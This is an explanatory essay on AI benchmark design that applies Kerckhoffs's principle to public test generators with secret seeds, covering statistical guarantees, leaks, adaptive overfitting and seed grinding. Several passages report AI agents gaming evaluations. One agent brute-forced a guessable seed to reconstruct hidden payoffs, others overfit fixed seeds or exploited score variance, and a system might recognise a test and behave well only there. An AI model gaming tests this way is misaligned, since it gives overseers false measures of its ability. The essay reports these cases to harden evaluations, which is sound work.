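# Kerckhoffs's principle in AI evaluation: public test generators and secret random seeds

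## Test generators, seeds and Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It dates from an 1883 article on military ciphers, and most civilian cryptography now follows it. Applied to AI testing, it suggests that the evaluator publish the program that generates the test scenarios and keep secret only the random seed, the number the program starts from. The developer of the tested system can then read exactly how the scenarios are generated without knowing which ones the system will face.

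The usual AI test, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions, each with a correct answer. Once somebody posts the questions online, a web crawl can collect them and a later model can train on them. A high score may then only mean that the model has memorized the answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a test as leaked once anybody has shared it online or sent it over a network. That covers nearly every test of a commercial model, because the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. On this view, no published, fixed benchmark can avoid leaking, even if everyone acts in good faith.

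### From seed to scenario

A generator is a program that takes a number, called the seed, and returns a test scenario, called an instance, along with its scoring key. A fixed calculation determines every random-looking choice in the instance from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same instance. In symbols, (x, k) = G(s), where s is the seed, x is what the tested system sees, and k is the key the evaluator uses to mark the system's response.

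In an invented example, the test is a simulated market. The tested system sets one seller's prices for 100 trading days, and the evaluator wants to know whether it competes or drifts into fixing prices with its rivals. The seed determines the number of sellers (3 to 12), each seller's cost of producing a unit, and the two days on which a supply shock cuts everybody's output. Seed 4711 might give seven sellers and shocks on days 31 and 74, while seed 4712 might give four sellers, one with far lower costs than the rest, and shocks on days 9 and 12. Because the program sets every cost and shock, it can also calculate the price that honest competition would produce each day, and the system is scored against those prices. A system that stays well above them for weeks is probably colluding. If each cost can take 200 values, there are about 2 × 10^31 possible markets, which is too many to memorise.

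Working generators have the same structure but more parts. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides a logic puzzle in invented letters, receipts and logbook notes. The program samples a hidden set of facts, derives clues from it and strengthens them until only one solution fits. A solver then proves that the solution is unique, and a second, brute-force solver checks the first on every instance. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, writes an instance as x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s), where τ picks one of twelve tasks, ℓ picks one of fifteen structural settings, p and c fix two orderings, and s is the seed. The program discards any candidate that fails its checks.

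Instances built from one template form a family. In the market generator, markets with one dominant seller could be a family. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) has 41 families, each a type of electrical engineering task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. Its generator takes a public case, redraws the numbers under a private seed, and keeps the draw only if a reference solver can still solve it. In a trial of eight draws per family, all 328 cases were solvable, and 40 of the 41 families gave eight distinct cases. The other family, which involves locating a faulty section of the network, gave only four because the fault can be in only a few places. A secret seed does little for a family that small, because someone could list all its cases in advance.

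The generator distribution describes how likely each possible instance is when the seed is random. In the market example, every number of sellers from 3 to 12 might be equally likely, always with two shocks. The use distribution describes the situations the system will encounter in real use and how often each occurs. These might be mostly markets with two or three big sellers and long stretches without a shock. Hiding the seed does not make the two distributions more similar.

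A mistake in a generator's code can also spoil a whole family of questions, whereas a wrong answer in a fixed list spoils only one. Trashchenkov found an off-by-one error in the scorer for the fault-location family only after three AI agents had all named the same section and the scorer had rejected it. The benchmark's self-checks had missed the error because the reference solver used the same faulty function. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) reports an audit of several collections of generators, which found subtle mismatches between the problems, their wording, the target answers and the scoring.

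### The requirement of 1883

In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The other five are that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, have a key that correspondents can remember without notes and change at will, work over the telegraph, be portable, and be easy to use.

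Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the system's physical parts (tables, codebooks and devices), not of the key. The French army of his day used a codebook, and he objected that if many officers carried it, the enemy could capture a copy in any engagement, even if every clerk was honest. He cited Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. So Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

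Claude Shannon made this a working assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949): "the enemy knows the system being used". His enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen. The equivalent for a test is a developer who has the generator's code and knows the generator distribution. Shannon made the assumption partly to keep the mathematics tractable, but he also argued that it is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find out any system eventually. He compared it to game theory, where each player assumes that the opponent has discovered the strategy being used.

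Real enemies may not know the system, and Shannon treated this uncertainty as additional key. If the enemy can't tell which of three types of cipher is in use, the type is the first part of the key. On this reading, an evaluator who hides the generator has only made the secret longer. The generator is a poor secret, because outsiders can guess much of it and replacing it after a leak means writing a new test. Shannon also noted that a cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy just applies the one inverse transformation. A fixed list of questions has the same weakness, because it is equivalent to a generator with only one seed.

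Ease of replacement is the other half of the argument. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the second and third requirements together to mean that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace, because any secret is a potential source of breakage. According to Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, people often forget the part about replacement. Kerckhoffs himself called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. An evaluator can change a secret much more easily than a scattered army can, because one party holds the seed and changing it means drawing another number. Trashchenkov treats a seed as used up once the evaluator discloses the round, and asks for a new one for any ranking that people will cite.

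Hiding a design can still have some value. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that attackers may have a harder time if someone builds a system as well as possible and then also conceals how it works. The case for openness is a good argument but not a proof. As *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) points out, it is largely about how people behave. Owners may, for instance, grow lax about flaws when outsiders can't look.

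### Ciphers and tests side by side

| Cryptography | AI evaluation | In the simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Generator | The program that builds markets |
| Key | Seed | The number that fixes sellers, costs and shock days |
| Attacker | Developer or tested system | A firm selling a pricing system, or the pricing system itself |
| Broken cipher | Misleading score | Fair prices in the test, collusion in real markets |

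This arrangement has a precedent in the CAPTCHA, the distorted-text puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2000, required in *CAPTCHA* that the test's code be public and that only the randomness the tester uses in each round be hidden. They described the underlying problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f is a function that gives the answers. These are the parts of a generator, apart from the seed. They also ruled out any test that depends on a secret database, such as one where the tester picks paragraphs from a secret book and asks whether they make sense. Anyone who got hold of the book could pass that test without being any cleverer.

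To follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an evaluator who publishes a test generator must still keep a seed secret. *Sophon* (2026), a spatial reasoning test for models that read images, has public evaluation seeds (42, 43 and 44), with a plan to switch to new ones if the old ones end up in training data. Eisner also publishes all seeds and writes that "nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed". That seems slightly too strong, because somebody still has to keep the next round's seed from the developer until the system has answered. Trashchenkov's design, with a public generator and a private seed, is the closest match to the principle. He describes it as "auditable in mechanism and private in content".

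The attacker's row in the table covers several different parties. One is a developer who might cheat. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a cleaner mode in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit on the road. Gal also ran a public competition on brain scans in which entrants had an incentive to find loopholes in the safety metric. He advises treating every evaluation as adversarial.

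An honest developer can do similar damage by accident, when test questions get into the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that trust, contracts and promises not to log questions may not be enough to prevent this, and cites evidence that such contamination inflates scores more for larger models. A secret seed looks most useful against this problem, because if the seed is drawn after training ends, the training data can contain the generated instances only by coincidence.

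*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that AI systems train on a large fraction of the internet, or can search it, and so might recognise any benchmark, directly or by inference. A system that recognises a test could behave well only for that test, without its developer's help. Cryptography has no close equivalent of an attacker that is also the system being tested.

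### A statistical test with a secret key

In one experiment, a public test failed against an opponent who had read it, and adding a secret key fixed the problem. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) addresses poisoned training data, which an attacker has doctored so that the trained system makes mistakes. One defence is to use a statistical test to check whether each new batch of data comes from the same source as a trusted batch. The experiment used the Mann–Whitney U test, which pools the two samples, ranks all the values and checks whether one sample tends to rank higher.

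An attacker who knows that the test only checks whether one sample ranks higher on average can beat it. In one example, the trusted sample was a million values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the attacker sent a million values that were all either −15 or 15. Half of the attacker's values were below practically all the trusted ones and half were above, so neither sample ranked higher on average. The test found no sign of a difference (p = 0.99), even though the samples were very different.

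The fix is to apply a secret random polynomial to both samples before ranking them. If the polynomial is x², for example, all the attacker's values become 225 and nearly all the trusted values fall below that, so the difference is obvious. Cheng and colleagues used nine secret polynomials of degree at most four, combined the nine p-values into one, and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting with samples of 50 values. The trusted data now had a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's values were at ±3, ±2, ±1 or ±0.5. The combined p-value stayed close to zero for poisoned samples, and the results for honest samples changed little.

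The result is encouraging but narrower than it looks. Some keys are useless. The attack still works against x³, for example, because it keeps extreme values in the same order. The coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, which leaves 234 possible polynomials, and only 39 of these differ in effect, because a constant term or a change of sign makes no difference to a two-sided rank test. Under Shannon's assumptions, an opponent would know all 39 and look for doctored data that pass most of them. Cheng and colleagues tried only the original two-valued attack, which takes no account of the polynomials, but they warn that an opponent who can alternate between sending data and watching how the system behaves may learn what got through.

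### What a test must do that a cipher need not

The comparison with ciphers may fail because a cipher only has to keep a message hidden, while a test has to measure something beyond itself. The evaluator wants to know how the system will set prices for real shops, under the use distribution, and the test can give a wrong answer even if the seed stays secret. The developer might have trained the system on thousands of markets it made with the public generator, or the system might notice that the market is a simulation and behave accordingly.

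Eisner partly concedes this, acknowledging that a laboratory that trained on the *EnigmaForge* generator could overfit to its surface patterns, which would weaken the claim to resist contamination. Training on generators is also ordinary practice. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 of them, with automatic checkers, for both training and evaluating models. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Kerckhoffs and proposes a sealed exam in which even the types of task stay confidential until scoring begins, so that nobody can prepare for them specifically.

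The CAPTCHA avoided this difficulty because its designers tied each test to a recognised open problem in AI, so that any program that passed could also be used to solve that problem. They therefore welcomed attempts that succeeded. No comparable proof connects fair pricing in a simulated market with fair pricing in a real one.

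## What a secret seed guarantees

A secret seed can't show how a pricing system will behave in real shops. It supports a narrower claim, which is that the test score fairly estimates how the system performs on the markets the generator makes, even if the developer has read every line of the generator's code. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer freezes the system, and makes no changes to it after that.
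2. The evaluator draws n seeds at random, independently of each other and of the system.
3. The system starts each instance afresh, with no memory of the others, and gets a mark between 0 and 1.
4. The evaluator counts every instance and reports the average mark.

Let p be the average mark the frozen system would get if it faced every possible seed, and let p̂ be its average over the n seeds drawn. The expected mark on one random seed is p, so p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the system's performance on the generator distribution. The developer may well have used the code to raise p, for instance by training on thousands of practice markets. But p is fixed after the freeze, and nothing the developer did earlier can steer the draw towards markets that suit the system.

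An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 markets and an error of 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05), the exponent is −5 and the bound is 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%. This means the measured rate is off by 5 points or more in at most about 1.3% of draws. If a system prices fairly in 870 of 1,000 markets, its true rate is between 82% and 92%, unless the draw was one of those. With only 100 markets the bound is 1.21, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Halving the error takes four times as many markets for the same bound. The number of possible markets doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 draws give the same guarantee for 10^31 possible markets as for a million.

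*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same bound and states it for a fixed function, meaning one chosen without looking at the sample. In a test with a generator, the freeze makes the system fixed in this sense.

### How long the seed must stay secret

The seed needs to be secret only while the developer can still change the system. Suppose the evaluator draws seed 4711 on Monday and the developer freezes the system on Friday. If the seed leaks on Wednesday, the developer can run the public generator with it and train on the exact market used in the test. If the evaluator waits until Saturday to draw the seed, there is nothing to leak before the freeze, provided nobody could have guessed the seed. The evaluator could then publish it, because a frozen system can't learn from it.

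If the system can look things up during the test, the seed has to stay secret until the system has given its last answer. Many tested systems are agents that search the web, read files and run programs, and an agent that found the seed could run the generator and copy the answer key. Trashchenkov therefore removes the answer key and the scoring code from each task before an agent sees it, and argues that a written instruction not to look would be no safeguard. He concedes that a determined agent could still find the scoring code by its full file path, and recommends sealed containers for competitive use. The seed also has to stay secret until the end of the test for a commercial model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the evaluator usually has only the developer's word that nobody changed the model during the test.

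The other exception is when the evaluator wants to give next year's model the same instances. The seed then has to stay secret until the developer has frozen that model too.

Eisner's claim that *EnigmaForge* has nothing to keep secret holds only for seeds he has finished using. Publishing the seeds of his 600 puzzles did not harm the results of the 25 models he tested, as long as the models had answered before publication. A 26th model tested on the same puzzles, however, would be tested on a fixed public set. New puzzles would avoid that but make the comparison with the other 25 models less precise, because the new puzzles might be easier or harder.

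### Testing the same system repeatedly

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual development loop, in which developers repeatedly run a public test suite, keep a change that raises the score and discard one that lowers it, so that the development process adapts to the suite. The same thing can happen with a hidden set of instances, even if the developer never sees them. Each score carries a little information about the instances, and the next version of the system depends on that information, so the system and the instances are no longer independent.

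Dwork and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using pure noise. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Half the points were for training, and the other half were the holdout, the set an analyst keeps back to check results. Their simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst's only mistake was to check the individual correlations on the holdout before using it again for the final score, which looks like ordinary caution.

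In theory, a public generator makes a reused hidden set even weaker, because it tells the developer the distribution the set was drawn from. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, studied an analyst who has this knowledge about a hidden sample of n items. The analyst asks questions about averages and chooses each one based on earlier answers. After on the order of n² questions, the analyst can reconstruct the sample and construct a question on which it gives a misleading answer. An earlier paper, Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), needed about n³ questions for a similar result.

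The attack looks impractical for now because it needs n² scored submissions, or a million for 1,000 hidden instances, and the proof uses a specially constructed distribution. A more realistic worry is the ordinary practice of repeatedly submitting changes and keeping those that score better.

The evaluator can solve this problem by drawing new seeds for every test. The twelfth version of a system may depend on everything the developer learned from the first eleven tests, but it can't depend on the seeds for the twelfth test, so its score is unbiased again. According to Dwork and colleagues, collecting a fresh holdout each time was the only known safe approach before their work. That is expensive if every item is a patient or a handwritten question. With a generator, a new test set requires only one more random number and another run of the system.

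Their remedy, the reusable holdout, was meant for data that is hard to replace. The analyst can use the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a submitted model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus a little random noise), the algorithm returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is gone, it returns no more results.

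The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the noise experiment it prevented the false 63%, and its reports were off by at most about 0.04. That experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover it.

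An evaluator could use the same method with a generator by treating the developer's practice instances as the training data. Evaluators seldom have a reason to, because using new seeds is simpler and gives exact scores. The method might be worthwhile if experts have to check every generated instance by hand.

### Reporting the best of many tries

Fresh seeds make each score unbiased, but the highest of several scores is still biased upward. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. If you test enough colours of jelly bean, one will eventually show a "significant" link to acne.

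Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a pricing system that each price fairly in exactly 80% of markets, and tests each version on its own 1,000 fresh markets. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 82.4% on average. With 100 markets per version, the highest would be about 87% on average.

The simplest fix is to test the winner once more on new seeds and report only that score. If the evaluator knows how many versions there were, a larger test also works. The chance that at least one of 20 scores is off by 5 points or more is at most 20 times the bound for a single score, or about 27%. Using 1,600 markets per version instead of 1,000 brings that bound back to 1.3%. Neither fix is possible if the developer can test in private and leave the failures unreported.

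Something like this happened at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by letting users type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Users can ask new questions every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on how many versions a company can test privately, for example three at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which also competes on the site.

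Evaluators can make the same mistake. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines tests on ProcGen, a collection of video games whose levels come from a generator. It compares two designs of game-playing system on three random draws of levels, without retraining the systems. In one game, the p-value for the difference in test scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the draws, so an evaluator could have reported either a significant difference or no significant difference. The paper recommends fixing the draws and the statistical tests before the analysis. As a similar precaution, Trashchenkov's software repeats a run after a technical fault, such as a dropped connection, but never after a bad answer, because repeating bad answers would turn the benchmark into a search for the best of several attempts.

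### Instances that resemble each other

A thousand instances may hold much less information than a thousand independent draws would. Suppose a market generator has a very large number of families, and the evaluator draws 40 at random, then 25 markets from each. If the markets in one family all have a dominant seller, a system that mishandles one of them will probably mishandle most of the others, so the last few markets drawn from that family add little information.

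The within-family correlation ρ measures how alike the results in a family are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different families) to 1 (always the same). With m instances in each family and n in total, the number of independent instances that would give an equally precise average is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For n = 1,000, m = 25 and ρ = 0.3, this is 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122. A correlation of 0.3 is substantial but plausible. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time overall, it means success rates differ between families with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The 95% margin of error grows from about 2.5 points to about 7.

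Drawing more markets from the same 40 families barely helps. Even with a million markets per family, n_eff stays below 40 / 0.3, or about 133. Drawing one market from each of 1,000 families would give an n_eff of 1,000.

The right value of n depends on which markets the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. If the generator contains only those 40 families, all equally likely, then 25 random markets from each cover every family, and Hoeffding's bound applies with n = 1,000. The lower figure, 122, applies if the 40 families are a random sample from a larger set. For kinds of market that the generator can't produce, even 122 is too high.

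Eisner's 600 puzzles come from 120 sets of hidden facts, which he calls families, each written up in five versions. He averages the scores within each family and calculates his margins of error by resampling the 120 averages. His test is equivalent to between 120 and 600 independent puzzles, depending on how similarly a model scores on the five versions of each set.

### Comparing public and private seeds

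Once an evaluator has published some seeds, comparing a model's scores on public and unpublished seeds can reveal an instance leak. A model trained on the public instances should do better on those than on fresh ones. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for a fixed set of programming tasks it had published 18 months earlier, because leaks had left the set "increasingly contaminated".

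With handwritten tasks, the difference between public and private scores is hard to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public half, with differences from −0.8 to +9.6 points, but the paper treats these as a signal for auditing, not as evidence of memorisation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a lower private score may mean that the private tasks are unfamiliar, harder, or both. A generator removes most of this ambiguity, because two sets drawn at random from the same program with the same settings can differ in difficulty only by chance.

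Trashchenkov ran this kind of comparison with three AI agents on his electrical engineering benchmark. For each of the 41 families, each agent attempted the public case and one new case generated from a private seed. A solution is valid if it breaks none of the task's physical or operational limits.

| Agent | Valid solutions, public | Valid solutions, private | Mean score, public | Mean score, private |
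|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode | 39 of 41 | 40 of 41 | 0.951 | 0.973 |

All three agents did slightly better on the private cases, the opposite of what a leak would cause. Trashchenkov thinks the private cases may have been marginally easier. The differences are tiny, since one task is worth 2.4 points. For 41 independent cases, Hoeffding's bound gives a 95% margin of about 21 points either way, and he calls a ranking on so few cases statistically fragile. The bound is too loose for scores this close to the maximum, though. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would get all 41 right only about 1% of the time, so a leak probably contributed little to Cursor's public score.

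The evaluator publishes only summary results for the private cases, because an agent's answer or the scorer's comments on a case would reveal the solution. The individual results must stay private as long as the evaluator may use the seed again. After the seed is retired, releasing them would do no harm and would let outsiders check the scores.

*PARAMETR-Bench* deliberately tries to cause a leak. It generates physics tasks, such as estimating the universe's expansion rate from simulated observations of galaxies. In 2026 the project published four seeds (10, 11, 12 and 13) for each of four tasks, along with the input data and correct answers, in the hope that web crawlers would collect them. Another four seeds stay private. If a later model has trained on the published material, it should do better on the public seeds than on the private ones. The project tested four models on both sets in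 May 2026 as a baseline. No leak can show up until developers train new models on data collected since then, and the project plans to check again after about a year.

The experiment may be too small to detect a moderate leak. Each model is tested on 16 instances per set, graded on a total of about 1,900 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria within an instance depend on each other, because an early mistake spoils later steps. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the 1,900 criteria would provide about as much information as 52 independent ones, and the public score would have to exceed the private score by roughly 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant. More seeds would help, but running the models costs money, and this is one person's project.

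Even a large experiment of this type can underestimate a leak, because some of what a model learns from leaked questions carries over to questions it hasn't seen. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately trained four models on the exact wording of 100 school arithmetic problems. Compared with accuracy on unleaked problems, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. A comparison of originals with paraphrases would therefore have shown a gap of only 6 points. The paper estimates that such a comparison misses 76% of the leak's effect, with a wide interval from 50% to 113%.

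A new seed should reveal more of the leak than a paraphrase. Opoku and Banahene's paraphrases kept the numbers and the answer, so a memorised answer was still correct, whereas a new seed usually changes both. But whatever the model has learned about solving that type of problem will still help on the new instance, so the comparison will miss that part of the gain.

Comparing public and private scores cannot detect training on the generator's output. Suppose the developer of a pricing system runs the public generator 100,000 times and trains on the results, without ever seeing a seed from either test set. The system gets better at all the markets the generator can make, so its public and private scores rise together and the expected gap between them stays at zero. Hoeffding's bound still applies, so both scores remain accurate estimates of p. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev define contamination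 as inflated performance that doesn't generalise, whether or not test questions were in the training data. By that definition, the pricing system is contaminated if its fair pricing fails to carry over to other markets, which only a test from outside the generator can show.

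## Drawing a seed that nobody can guess or choose

Hoeffding's bound holds only if the seeds are drawn independently of the tested system. The developer, or the system itself, can break that independence by working out the seed in advance and preparing for the test instances it generates. The evaluator can break it by trying many seeds and keeping one that gives the result they want. These problems need different defences, because an evaluator can hand-pick a seed that nobody else could guess, and a seed that nobody picked for its result, such as the current year, may still be easy to guess.

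### Guessing the seed

Many programs use 32-bit seeds, which allow 2^32 or about 4.3 billion values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Suppose the market generator needs a millisecond to build a market. A system that has seen the start of its first market can run the public generator on one seed after another until the same start appears. One processor would try every seed in about 50 days, and a thousand would need 72 minutes. The developer could also do this work before the test and store the results.

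Each extra bit in a seed doubles the work of guessing it. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. But the length helps only if the evaluator draws at random from the whole range. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a date used as a seed is about as easy to guess as a 15-bit number. Consecutive seeds are also risky, because a system that has identified one can guess the next.

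The seed usually feeds a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns one number into a long random-looking sequence. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) describes an early one by John von Neumann, which squares a number and keeps the middle digits. The square of 4711 is 22,193,521, so the next number is 1935, and the one after that is 7442. Anyone who sees 1935 and knows the method can calculate every number that follows.

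Ordinary modern generators have much better statistical properties, but many are still predictable. After seeing 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs of the Mersenne Twister, the default in Python, anyone can calculate all the later ones. If a market generator used it for small daily movements in demand, a system could use the early movements to predict the rest. A cryptographic generator prevents this, because even someone who has its code and a long stretch of its output can't feasibly work out the next number. If the seed is short, though, an opponent can still find it by running the generator on every possible seed.

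The US Census Bureau added random noise to its 2020 census statistics to protect people's answers, and it chose a cryptographic generator to supply the randomness. Garfinkel and Leclerc, of the Bureau, estimated that the noise would take about 90 terabytes of random data. The Bureau had kept the details of its older method secret, partly because nobody had shown that it would still protect people if the details were published. With the new method, it could release the code, including more than 62,000 lines of Python from a 2018 trial, and rely on keeping the random numbers secret. It planned to seed the generator from both the operating system and a hardware instruction in Intel's chips, because outside reviewers were uneasy about trusting the hardware alone.

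*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a guessable seed can inflate a score. The task comes from MLS-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents write machine-learning programs. The program has to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and a good one balances trying new options against sticking with the best so far. The test environment took its seed from a visible parameter. One agent wrote the seed 42 into its program. Another searched about 200,000 candidates for the seed that reproduced what it had seen in the first round, reconstructed the hidden payoffs, and then chose the best option every time. The score rose from about 0.4, which a genuine solution would get, to a perfect 1.0.

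The submitted program opened no private files and looked like a competent solution. Shao and colleagues constructed this case as a deliberate probe and found no exploits in 139 ordinary runs on the benchmark's Lite version, so it is little evidence of how often agents do this. They propose drawing seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent can't enumerate. That would have defeated the search, since 200,000 candidates amount to less than 18 bits. The evaluator would also have to keep the seed where the agent can't read it, even if the seed is 128 bits long.

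A system can exploit a seed without identifying it if the evaluator keeps using the same one. *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of long tasks for AI agents, includes one on controlling a simulated two-legged walker. In an early version, the scorer ran a single simulation from a fixed seed, and agents could adapt to its feedback. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 simulations. The developers then switched to a hidden set of several seeds.

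### Generators that give the answers away

A long seed doesn't help if the generator can make too few distinct instances. Suppose a simpler market generator gives all sellers the same cost. With 10 possible numbers of sellers, 200 possible costs and 4,950 possible pairs of shock days, it can make 9.9 million markets. A developer can generate them all and store the right price for every day. At 400 bytes per market, the table is about 4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. The system then only has to look up the market it is in. A 256-bit seed for this generator gives only about as much protection as a 23-bit one.

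Changing the sellers' names would multiply the number of instances, but the table would still work for a system that ignored the names. Unequal probabilities also make guessing easier. If one market came up in a tenth of all draws, a developer could prepare for a tenth of the test by studying that market alone.

The fuller generator, with a separate cost for each seller, has about 2 × 10^31 possible markets (about 104 bits), far too many for a table. With a 32-bit seed, however, it could produce at most 4.3 billion of them, so the generator needs a long seed as well as a large set of possible markets.

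A secret seed can't stop an agent from exploiting patterns that are the same for every seed. In another probe by Shao and colleagues, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects, so an agent's program considered only earlier variables as possible causes. Its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639, even though it had inferred no causal directions from the data. Shao and colleagues recommend shuffling the variables before showing them to the agent.

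### Choosing a seed to suit the result

An evaluator with a stake in the outcome can try many seeds and keep the one that gives the best result, a practice known as seed grinding. Suppose a system prices fairly in 60% of markets and the test consists of 200 markets. Chance alone makes the score vary between seeds with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of 1,000 seeds inflates the score by about 11 points.

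| Seeds tried | Expected best score (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 76% |

A reader who sees only the published 71% would calculate the usual 95% margin of about 6 points and conclude that the true rate is at least 65%. A rival who kept the worst of the 1,000 seeds could report about 49%. Readers can't tell from the seed whether it was selected this way, because 4711 looks the same whether the evaluator tried it first or last.

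Running a system on 1,000 sets of 200 markets takes a lot of compute, but the evaluator may not have to do it. If it knows that the system does badly when there are few sellers, it can run only the generator, count the sellers and pick a seed that gives markets with many of them. If the correlation between this count and the real score is 0.5, the evaluator gets half the gain, between 5 and 6 points, with very little compute.

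Rankings are easier to distort than single scores. If two systems both have a true rate of 60% and fail on unrelated markets, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Someone who tried 1,000 seeds and picked the best one for the favoured system would put it about 16 points ahead.

The tested system can also exploit luck if it controls the randomness. In an *EdgeBench* task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results improved its chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

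One defence against grinding is to use a number that obviously didn't come from a search. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for programs that solve a type of logic problem, selected its problems with the seed 2026, according to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026). That leaves little room for grinding, although dishonest organisers could still choose between a few natural-looking numbers or adjust the selection program. But anyone could have guessed the seed months earlier, and an entrant who also had the selection program and the list of problems could have worked out the selection before submitting. The organisers published the program and recorded which version of the system library they ran it with, presumably because the same seed might produce a different selection with another version.

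### The SMT-COMP procedure

SMT-COMP, an annual competition in automated reasoning, deals with both problems simply. The entrants are SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The test problems come from a public library. The seed determines which of them the competition uses and how a program scrambles their text to make them harder to recognise.

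The rules for 2026, by Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, set out three steps:

1. The teams submit their final solvers by the end of 10 June, and later versions don't count. This prevents anyone from tuning a solver to the selected problems.
2. Each team supplies an integer with its solver. The organisers add up these integers, leaving out those for their own solvers, and take the sum modulo 2^30, which means the remainder after division by about 1.07 billion. This prevents the organisers from choosing the seed.
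3. The organisers add the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a later day, multiplied by 100 and cut to a whole number. This prevents the last team to submit from choosing the seed.

The second step works as long as one team picks its integer at random from the full range and the others choose theirs without knowing it. Adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one, modulo 2^30, only shifts all the possible values around a circle, so the sum is still uniformly random.

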